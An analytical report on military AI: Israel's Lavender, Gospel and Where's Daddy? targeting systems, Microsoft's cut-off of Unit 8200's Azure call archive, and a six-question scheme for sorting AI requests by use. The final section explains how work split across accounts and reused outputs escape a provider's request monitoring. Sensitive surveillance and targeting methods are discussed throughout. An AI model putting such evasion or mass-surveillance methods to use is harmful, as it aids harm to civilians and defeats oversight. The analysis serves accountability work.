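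Human Rights Watch (2024) identified positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's likely method, based on a 2023 presentation by an officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that also kept an archive of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An army may have a list of confirmed militants, but it has no list of confirmed civilians, so the algorithm has to compare the militants with people whose status nobody has checked. The score therefore measures how closely someone's records resemble those of militants the army had already found, which doesn't show that the person has done anything.

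A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. All of these have innocent explanations, and some become common in war. One officer told Abraham that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the fighting. Families also change address when they flee their homes, so a model trained on these signs before the fighting could give displaced civilians higher scores.

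A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers as examples in the training data. A model trained that way will flag people who communicate like civil defence workers, so it could reproduce its examples perfectly and still pick out civilians. A test that used the same loose definition would count those results as correct.

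### The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

The Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings as targets. Human Rights Watch lists its targets as military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military said the Gospel helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven. Much less is known about how it works than about how Lavender works.

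The Where's Daddy? system tracked the phones of people the military had already marked and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The officers told Abraham that the military preferred to bomb homes partly because its surveillance systems could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, while finding the same man during a military operation took more work.

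Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how the tool works. It also warned that phone data is an unreliable way to locate a person, because people swap phones in an emergency and location estimates based on cell towers are imprecise. Abraham's sources said that, on several occasions, a bomb hit a house when the intended target was not inside.

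Tracking a phone is surveillance by any ordinary definition. An agency could use the same alert to learn when a suspect meets visitors or to arrange an arrest, but in this procedure the air force used it to time strikes.

### Where the figures come from

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on where the military set the threshold. The figure does not show how many people Israel attacked or killed.

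Intelligence staff estimated the error rate of about 10% by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Based on that result, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

A random sample of several hundred cases is enough for a rough estimate of an error rate. If the sample was 300, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%. For a list of 37,000, that would mean between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 people marked by mistake. But this assumes that the sample represents the list at its peak, which is doubtful because lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them and so changes the error rate. The staff also had to judge who was "affiliated" from intelligence files, which may have contained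 the same mistakes as the data Lavender used.

The review time comes from a single officer, B., who said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day. He used the time to check that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name probably meant a mistake. This is a participant's own account of what he did, unlike the averages for the US campaign in Iran, but other officers may have worked differently.

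At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour days. B. checked "dozens" a day, which would have taken him only 20 minutes if he checked 60. He may have had many other duties, and someone still had to estimate how many civilians each strike would kill, but a lack of time doesn't fully explain why the checks were so brief.

### The military's denial and later evidence

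The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

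Parts of the denial could be true alongside the officers' account. A database can contain scores, and officers can treat a list as confirmed even if it lacks that formal status. Officers under pressure may also not follow the directives. The claim about prediction is harder to accept. In the 2023 presentation, the Unit 8200 officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

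The two sides also disagree about how much harm to civilians the military accepted. Two of Abraham's sources said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in the first weeks for each junior militant Lavender marked. The IDF said it assesses every strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians. If the sources are right, wrongly marking one man could lead to the deaths of everyone in his building.

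Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a tool for monitoring evacuations rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but said it could not document when and where the military used them. Its strongest new evidence concerned the evacuation tool, because the military had apparently published some of that tool's data online by mistake. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites an April 2024 statement in which UN experts criticised the "purported" use of AI in Gaza. The word "purported" suggests that the experts were reacting to press reports and had not established the facts themselves.

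In June 2026 Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. They discuss it in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. Rehak credits journalists for the details of the data, so the paper mainly adds technical and legal analysis to facts already reported. In September, Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *‘NAZA’*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, compared with six sources in the original investigation. Abraham also wrote that investigation, so the film isn't independent confirmation.

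*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Still, the evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Israeli officers have themselves described software that ranks people by how similar they are to militants. The claim that other officers accepted its results almost automatically depends on anonymous testimony, though several people gave consistent accounts.

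### How the threshold changes the list

Even an accurate classifier can wrongly flag many people when it searches a whole population for a small group. Suppose that a population of 2 million includes 30,000 militants, and that a classifier flags 90% of the militants and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 27,000 militants and 19,700 other people, so about 42% of the people on its list would not be militants.

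When militants make up a small share of the population, which statisticians call a low base rate, even a small error rate among civilians produces many mistakes, as in the search for foreign agents among the prayer app's users.

Officers can shorten or lengthen the list by moving the threshold, without changing the model. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates for a stricter and a looser setting:

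| Threshold | Militants caught | Others flagged | Militants on the list | Others on the list | Share of list who are not militants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 1,970 | 10% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 19,700 | 42% |
| Loose | 97% | 4% | 29,100 | 78,800 | 73% |

Loosening the setting from strict to middle adds 9,000 militants and 17,730 other people, or about two others for each militant. Loosening it again adds only 2,100 militants and 59,100 others, or 28 for each militant. By then the easiest militants to find are already on the list, and most people just below the threshold are civilians who look slightly suspicious.

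The example's numbers are not estimates for Lavender, and the two 90% figures measure different things. Lavender's reported 90% is the share of people in the army's sample from the list who were militants. In the example, 90% of all militants end up on the list. The army couldn't have measured that share from its sample, which included no one the system had passed over. A commander would learn very little from a briefing that described either system as "90% accurate".

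B.'s account suggests that demand for targets sometimes determined the threshold. On days when nobody scored high enough to authorise a strike, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting at his unit to produce more. At times the military also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system began to return police officers and civil defence staff. An army would find it much harder to defend a threshold that drops when the list runs out than a fixed one supported by evidence about its error rate, because nothing about the people just below the threshold has changed.

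A proper second check could remove most of the mistakes. If analysts reviewed everyone on the middle list and correctly judged 95% of both groups, they would keep 25,650 militants and 985 others, and the share of mistakes would fall from 42% to under 4%. Checking only whether the target is male would remove far fewer. Even if half of the 19,700 people listed by mistake were women, 9,850 men would remain, and a classifier trained on male militants would probably flag mostly men.

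### What one score can lead to

Lavender might give a man in Gaza a score of 83 because he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant and has changed phones twice in a year. An analyst who studies how Hamas recruits might read his file along with 200 others and write a report that names nobody. A surveillance officer might use the score to decide whose calls to translate first, and learn after a month that the group organises football matches. A targeting officer might nominate him for attack. The software does the same calculation on the same data in all three cases. Whether the result is analysis, surveillance or targeting support depends only on which office receives the score and what its procedure requires next.

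According to the officers, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists during the war. Before then, an officer who wanted to nominate a person for assassination had to build a case from several kinds of evidence. Afterwards, a score above the threshold was enough. The officers describe a change in what the army permitted, and nothing in their account suggests that the model had to work differently.

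Police can use similar systems to decide whom to watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares Lavender with systems for monitoring populations, including IJOP in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. IJOP draws on many kinds of records, even second-hand car databases. Of the systems compared, only Lavender led to deaths. That difference comes from what the authorities do with the people flagged, since Lavender and IJOP both combine many records to single people out.

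In the invented case of Karim, the request for a location was the first good reason to suspect targeting. In Gaza, waiting for such a request would be too late, because under the procedure the officers described, a man became a target when his score crossed the threshold, before the Where's Daddy? system tracked him. A company hosting such a model might see millions of routine calculations and no mention of a strike, because the threshold could be in a memo that never passed through its servers.

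Neither of the limits Anthropic kept in its dispute with the Pentagon would have prevented a foreign system like Lavender. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans. The limit on fully autonomous weapons would not apply either, because Lavender is not one, according to Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for years for a treaty against such weapons. Anthropic's public rule against tracking people would apply, but the company can waive it for a government. To exclude a system like Lavender, a contract would have to restrict the scoring of whole populations or specify what a customer may do with the scores.

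### Automation bias and orders to accept

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies, including some of military applications, in which people who used digital tools checked the results less carefully and sometimes kept trusting them despite contradictory information. It adds that people over-rely on such tools more when they are stressed or must produce many targets quickly, and both conditions applied in Gaza.

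B.'s account fits this pattern in one respect. He said the quick check became the protocol after staff realised that Lavender was right most of the time. If nine in ten results are correct, a reviewer has a 35% chance of seeing ten correct ones in a row, and it is natural to look less closely at the eleventh. Checking only that the target was male would have made the system seem more accurate than it was. That check could reveal an error only when the target was a woman, so a reviewer who saw a hundred wrongly marked men would have approved them all without noticing a mistake.

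But automation bias explains only part of what the officers describe. They said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to find out why it had flagged someone. One officer told the Guardian he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Even an officer who distrusted the system would have been under the same instruction. Training staff to recognise their own bias would help if they were free to reject a target and failed to, but it would do little where the procedure discouraged them from checking.

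Some officers defended the arrangement. One argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time in a war, and that the army had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, because grief and anger also cause mistakes, and nobody has published an error rate for the older, slower procedure. But it only supports using the score alongside a person's judgement. Under the laws of war, a person must be presumed a civilian when there is doubt, and a 20-second check that the target is male does not resolve that doubt.

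The army could have done more checking than it did. A hundred analysts working 12 hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about a month. That would have slowed the bombing, which the government apparently did not want. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets."

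By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI made bombing on this scale possible and made it look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. The second claim is more convincing. A prime minister who did not care about targets might have ordered much of the bombing without any software, but officers and lawyers would have found it harder to approve strikes without a name and a reason for each.

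An army could test whether its reviewers do more than approve names. It could secretly add people it knows are civilians to the list, with safeguards to prevent any strike on them, and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers who check only a target's sex would approve all the men added this way.

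## Microsoft and Unit 8200's stored phone calls

In August 2025, journalists reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where customers rent storage, computing power and AI tools. Seven weeks later, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of these services. This is the clearest public case of a large provider withdrawing service from a military intelligence customer after deciding that the customer had broken its terms.

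### From tens of thousands of suspects to millions of people

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* appeared on 6 August as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call. It draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. According to these sources, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

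Sariel wanted everyone's calls because of a wave of stabbings in Israel in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, so monitoring only known suspects would have missed them. An officer who served under Sariel described the solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

By July 2025, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders don't know how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other Israeli units also buy cloud services from Microsoft. Unit 8200 may also never have reached its goal of a million calls an hour. If calls lasted three minutes on average, that rate would produce 1.2 million hours of audio a day and reach 200 million hours in less than six months. The unit must have fallen short of the goal, deleted older calls or stored them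 in a more compact form.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army needed to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Other sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Both accounts may be true, since an archive that broad will contain both real threats and something to hold against almost anyone. The article doesn't link any particular strike or foiled attack to a recording.

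Recording the phone calls of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything is mass surveillance even under the narrowest definition, which counts only collection. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance also covers civilians in every country, not only Americans.

### Transcription, translation and the word for "payment"

An analyst can't search a recording for a word until the speech is transcribed. A thousand people listening for 2,000 hours a year each would need a century to get through 200 million hours of audio. Without transcription software, an archive of that size is therefore useful mainly for looking up the calls of a person already under suspicion.

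The Associated Press (AP) described this work in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), six months before the archive became public. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. The officer used Azure to search long texts for terms and patterns, such as people giving each other directions. The military could then compare the results with its own targeting systems, including Lavender, to pinpoint a location.

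The AP also found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the war. The increase may partly reflect a low starting point, and it doesn't show what the military used the tools for. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which bought OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI would presumably have depended on Microsoft to notice if the military broke OpenAI's usage policy.

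One of two mistakes described in the AP's full report, which The Durango Herald carried, involved an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. Translation software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. The officer who described the case caught it only because he happened to be there. He said it could have put people on target lists for talking about payments.

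The same officer found a spreadsheet attached to the profiles of several people whom the system had marked as possible militants. It was the only incriminating evidence in their files. The spreadsheet was titled "finals" in Arabic and listed at least 1,000 students due to sit an exam in one part of Gaza. The software may have translated the title correctly and still misidentified the list's purpose.

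The officer stopped both mistakes, but said he had also seen targeting errors based on bad translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The AP does not identify the software responsible, so these cases are evidence about machine translation in intelligence work, not about Microsoft's product in particular. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, sometimes invents text, including violent rhetoric. An invented threat would look odd and do little harm in a transcript of a sales call, but it is more dangerous in an intelligence file because analysts are looking for threats.

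The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call that it uses to identify a target. The rule is sensible, but the officer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio, and the volume of calls makes careful checking harder. If software transcribed a million calls an hour and inserted a threatening phrase into one in every 100,000, it would produce 240 false leads a day, mixed in with the real ones. Reviewers would also never see the calls in which the software had turned a real threat into something harmless.

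### The review that found nothing and the review that found something

Microsoft's first inquiry followed the AP's report and complaints from employees. It combined an internal review with fact-finding by an outside firm and included interviews with dozens of employees. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Fortune wrote that the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

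Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. These gaps do not explain why the first inquiry missed the archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers.

After the August investigation, Microsoft told +972 Magazine that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services and that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, although Microsoft had said in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

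On 15 August Microsoft opened a second inquiry and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The company said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They did not open the ministry's files or listen to any calls.

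Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result to employees on 25 September. The inquiry had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by a ministry unit, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

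Smith's wording was cautious. He did not name the unit or say outright that it had conducted mass surveillance, which the investigators could hardly have proved, since they had not listened to the recordings. Microsoft seems to have been blunter in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a Guardian report that the company told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the services properly. The summary does not mention restoring any service.

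Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. It still sells the ministry software, consulting, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, and still helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. The AP had counted at least 635 Israeli military subscriptions. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to another subscription.

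### What a cloud provider can see without opening the files

To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know how much storage the customer uses, in which country, and which services it has switched on. The company also has the names customers give their subscriptions, their requests for technical help and its own staff's emails. Microsoft had all of this for Unit 8200. The AP saw a subscription named "8200" and an urgent support request from the unit's base for Microsoft to postpone maintenance because of the war.

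A cloud company can't tell from these records whose calls are in the files. A bank that records its customer service lines also stores huge amounts of audio and pays for transcription, and for translation if it has customers abroad. If the cloud company investigated every customer who used its services this way, most of them would be businesses such as banks.

But Unit 8200's job, unlike a bank's, is to intercept communications. It was storing more audio than its own servers could hold, and Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with it. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Given the customer, the volume and the file type, somebody should have asked what the files contained, even if no single record was suspicious.

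Microsoft's statement that it was unaware may have been true if "Microsoft" meant its leadership in the United States. Staff in Israel could have guessed what the files were and not reported it. Some may not have been free to report it, because an employee with an Israeli security clearance might break the law by describing a secret project to an investigator from head office. In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft doesn't say that this happened, but it promises to review how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the US.

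The second inquiry seems to have used mostly the same kinds of records as the first. The main difference was that the Guardian had told the investigators which unit, country and type of data to look for. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. So the company's only warning of the breach came from people who leaked secrets to journalists, and providers can't rely on such leaks.

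Reading customers' files would catch more abuse, but hospitals and law firms use the same cloud, and they could not trust a company that opened their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Classifiers like those OpenAI runs for the Pentagon would not help, because they check requests to a model and a stored recording involves no such request. A less intrusive option would be to require an intelligence agency to state in writing what it is storing once the volume passes an agreed limit. The agency could lie, but the provider would then have a clear breach to act on and would not need to interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance", which Microsoft's public statements on the case never define.

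Some clouds let the provider see even less. Emaan Haseem, a software engineer whom Google fired after a protest, told the AP about working on a "sovereign cloud", which is so separate from the rest of Google's network that the company can't access or track the data in it. Haseem later learned from media reports that Google was building one for Israel. Google did not answer the AP's question about whether it had such a contract. Governments have good reasons to want this, since it also keeps out foreign courts and spies. But a provider investigating a customer on such a cloud would have little evidence besides invoices and what its engineers remember.

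### Where the recordings went

The recordings were probably gone by the time Microsoft disabled the storage. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's report that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data, which was moved out quickly after the August articles appeared. Sources said it might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

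Microsoft's decision to investigate first gave the customer enough time to move the data. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second would take a little over a week, and 50 days passed between the articles and Smith's announcement. Microsoft could have frozen the storage on the first day, but it would have been acting against a government based on a newspaper article, before checking its own records.

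Israel already had other suppliers. Google and Amazon have provided its military with cloud and AI services since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. The digital rights group EFF urged both companies to follow Microsoft's example and complained that neither had been as responsive. The unit could also have bought its own machines. One source told +972 Magazine that this would have been considerably cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, and some of the unit's members had disliked storing secrets abroad.

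Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) says that Azure was valuable to the military for its real-time processing and advanced models as well as its storage, and that a switch would take time. The recordings can be played from any server, but engineers have to rebuild and retest the software that transcribes and searches millions of them. The cut-off probably slowed the unit down for a while, but it did not delete the calls.

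### Too little, or none of Microsoft's business

Microsoft's critics welcomed the decision but wanted it to go further. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former employees, pointed out that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" of the Israeli military, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch and other groups, including Amnesty International, asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. A year after a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

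Microsoft can reply that it acted on what it could show. It had evidence about particular subscriptions, and cancelling everything would also have ended work that protects Israeli civilians from cyberattacks. That fairly defends its choice in September 2025, but it gives less reason for confidence in the remaining contracts. Microsoft's method failed to find the archive in May, so it can't show much about the hundreds of subscriptions that no newspaper has described. The complaint that Microsoft acted late also has some force, because the AP had reported the link between Azure, mass surveillance and targeting in February, three months before the first inquiry ended without finding a breach.

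The opposite objection is that an American software company should not have interfered with an ally's intelligence service. Israel faces attacks, and officers said the archive had helped prevent some. If the unit missed a warning while it rebuilt its system elsewhere, Israelis could die because of Microsoft's decision. The U.S. government has export controls and diplomats for deciding what help an ally should get, and voters can remove the leaders responsible for those decisions.

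Smith's written answer was that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell. The customer had also accepted terms that, according to Microsoft, ruled out this use. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, so officials knew of the risk. An Israeli security official told the AP that the cut-off had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. He had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but if he was right, the decision endangered nobody and also did very little for the Palestinians in the recordings.

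The better argument for the cut-off is the one Anthropic made to the Pentagon, that a seller may refuse to take part even when the buyer can go elsewhere. Microsoft was in an easier position because Israel already had other cloud suppliers. Microsoft would have less freedom with the Pentagon, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 restricts such cut-offs.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

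The inquiry ended in early June 2026. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft would improve the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and review its handling of security clearances. Microsoft also promised to re-examine its policies when a project or conflict changes, give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use, and offer them more ways to raise concerns.

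Checks before signing the contract would probably not have been enough. Unit 8200 was already a customer, and an intelligence officer said that enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls in the cloud grew after October 2023, when the army expected to stay in Gaza. A review prompted by the start of a war is more likely to catch such a change, if someone asks the customer what it is storing.

The most useful change may be a reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review, which Microsoft had already opened in autumn 2025. Employees can use it, anonymously if they wish, to report uses of the company's technology that they believe break its policies. Since some staff in Israel apparently had a good idea of what the audio files were, a trusted channel might have exposed the archive years earlier. Microsoft says it does not allow retaliation against people who report. But it fired four workers in 2025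 who had joined protests over Gaza, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) warns that the firings may deter others from speaking up.

The investors behind that filing also object that the June summary includes no deadlines, no remedy for the people recorded and no finding on whether the military used the data to choose targets. They are right about the last point, although Microsoft could hardly have known this without reading the files. They want a public report on whether the company's human rights checks work. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders will vote on the new one on 8 December.

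## Sorting ordinary requests: translation, summaries and pattern analysis

A usage policy might list transcribing calls for Unit 8200, writing summaries in Maven and finding patterns in Gaza's phone records as ordinary analysis. A provider, integrator or officer handling a similar request has to sort it before anyone knows how the output will be used. The cases suggest six questions for sorting such requests. No government or company uses them as a set, and someone more concerned about delays than privacy could reasonably weigh them differently.

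1. Whose data is it? Agencies hold foreign armies' radio traffic and Americans' location records, often in the same system.
2. Does the request single out a person? "Where is the brigade?" does not, but "Where is Karim?" does.
3. How many people does it cover? The count includes everyone whose records the software searches, even if it returns only one name.
4. What authority does the user have? It may come from a warrant, a court-approved programme, an executive order or just a purchase.
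5. How many human decisions separate the output from the use of force?
6. Can anyone check afterwards what the user asked and what happened to the answer?

The answers sort a request into analysis, surveillance or targeting support, and some requests fall into more than one category. They don't determine whether the work is justified, since some surveillance and some strikes are justified. A request is clear if no plausible answer to an open question would change its category. Otherwise the category depends on a missing fact, and the sensible response is to ask for it.

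A request that covers many people isn't necessarily abusive. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reports that the FBI ran about 3.2 million searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data in the first half of 2021. Almost all came from a few batch searches by one user and concerned possible victims of a Russian hacking threat. A ranking of forty protesters would cover far fewer people but be much more worrying.

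Authority to hold data doesn't always include authority to search it. The FBI may keep certain Section 702 data, but a 2024 law generally bars it from searching that data solely for evidence of a crime, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

A human decision should count only if the person could say no, had time to think and saw evidence besides the model's conclusion. By that standard, the Israeli officer's 20-second check that a target was male barely counts. If nobody can check afterwards, the provider has to take the user's word on the other five questions.

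### Ten requests, one change at a time

Most requests in the table differ from the request in the row above in one main respect. The last three columns contain interpretations of published texts. Lawyers could dispute these interpretations, which assume that a person approves any strike. Anthropic's two limits were on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

| Request | How the test sorts it | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon | OpenAI's published contract terms |
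|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a foreign radio broadcast | Clear: analysis | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Translate an intercepted call between two foreign officers | Depends on what happens next | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed for foreign intelligence |
| Translate the same call with a strike on one speaker pending | Clear: targeting support | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise a foreign brigade's movements | Depends on who receives it | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
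| List where the brigade's commander slept each night this month | Surveillance; targeting support if someone plans to attack | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed for foreign intelligence |
| List the contacts of a suspected militant's phone abroad | Surveillance; depends on whether any contacts are American | Forbidden | Allowed if the contacts are foreign | Allowed if the contacts are foreign |
| List the contacts of an American's phone in Ohio | Clear: surveillance, though its legality depends on the authority | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
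| Count the phones at a protest in Ohio | Analysis, if nobody keeps the identifiers | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Rank the protesters by threat | Clear: surveillance | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Estimate how many people sleep in a building abroad | Depends on why | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the broadcast and the ranking of protesters get much the same answer under all three texts. For the other requests, the widest gap is between Anthropic's public policy, which protects foreign officers as well as Americans, and the terms for the Pentagon, which mostly protect Americans. A government contract that waives the tracking clause would close much of that gap.

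The two requests to translate the intercepted call have identical wording, so only someone who knows about the pending strike can tell them apart. Urgency may not distinguish them, because an analyst checking whether a ceasefire is holding will also be in a hurry.

A summary of the brigade's movements may cover 3,000 soldiers without revealing anything personal about any of them, but an attacker could use the list of where the commander spends his nights to find him. Anthropic's policy is unclear about the brigade summary because it exempts aggregated analysis but names battlefield management as a forbidden form of tracking.

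A search through phone contacts can quickly grow to cover many people. If each phone has 50 contacts, the first list contains 50 numbers. Adding those people's contacts brings in up to 2,500 more, and another step adds up to 125,000. An analyst who types "find the network around this phone" hasn't said where to stop, and a list that began with a militant abroad may soon include Americans. If it includes a phone in Ohio, OpenAI's published terms seem to protect its owner more than Anthropic's limit did, because OpenAI's terms aren't confined to mass surveillance.

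The same file can be used to count the phones at the protest and to rank their owners. If the software keeps the identifiers after the count, someone can ask for the ranking later. Anthropic's policy appears to forbid the ranking on several grounds. Besides tracking people without consent, the ranking could count as predictive policing, a suggestion about whom to investigate, or a score for social behaviour. Anthropic also tells users not to have agents build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics, which probably include their politics.

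A disaster agency planning an evacuation and an officer estimating how many civilians a bomb would kill both need to know how many people sleep in a building. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists the officer's task, collateral damage estimation, among the targeting tasks that tools in Maven support. The estimate is targeting support, but it is also one of the steps most likely to stop a strike. If a provider refused to help, the officer might have a worse estimate and still drop as many bombs. But if the model estimates 3 people when the true number is 30, the officer loses a reason to call off the strike. A provider could reasonably allow these estimates if the software also shows how old the evidence is and how uncertain the number is.

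### What the text of a request leaves out

A model has only the text of a request and any attached data. These usually don't include the user's purpose, because people don't explain to a translation tool why they want a translation. A provider could require a reason for each request. Some users would lie or type "analysis" every time, but even a false reason would leave a record that someone could later compare with what happened.

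Armed forces also divide the work. In the case of Karim, a linguist might have the voice message translated, an analyst ask for the eleven earlier messages, a map specialist ask about the old mill, and an officer request a one-page summary of a man's habits. Each request is routine. Anthropic's policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts to avoid detection, but these four people are doing their jobs and hiding nothing. The provider would have to connect their four accounts to notice the pattern, and they may belong to different units and reach the model through different software.

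People also reuse a model's answers. A model might write a report on smuggling in a valley in March, and a targeting cell might copy two paragraphs of it into a file in June. Even perfect monitoring of requests would miss this, because nobody asked the model for anything in June.

On a classified network, the government may withhold the facts a provider needs to judge a request, such as the pending strike, the rules of engagement or the court order behind a search. Microsoft faced a similar problem with Unit 8200, because it could read the unit's invoices but not its files. A provider that wants to refuse some requests based on their wording therefore has to guess, and it can refuse acceptable requests or allow ones it meant to refuse.

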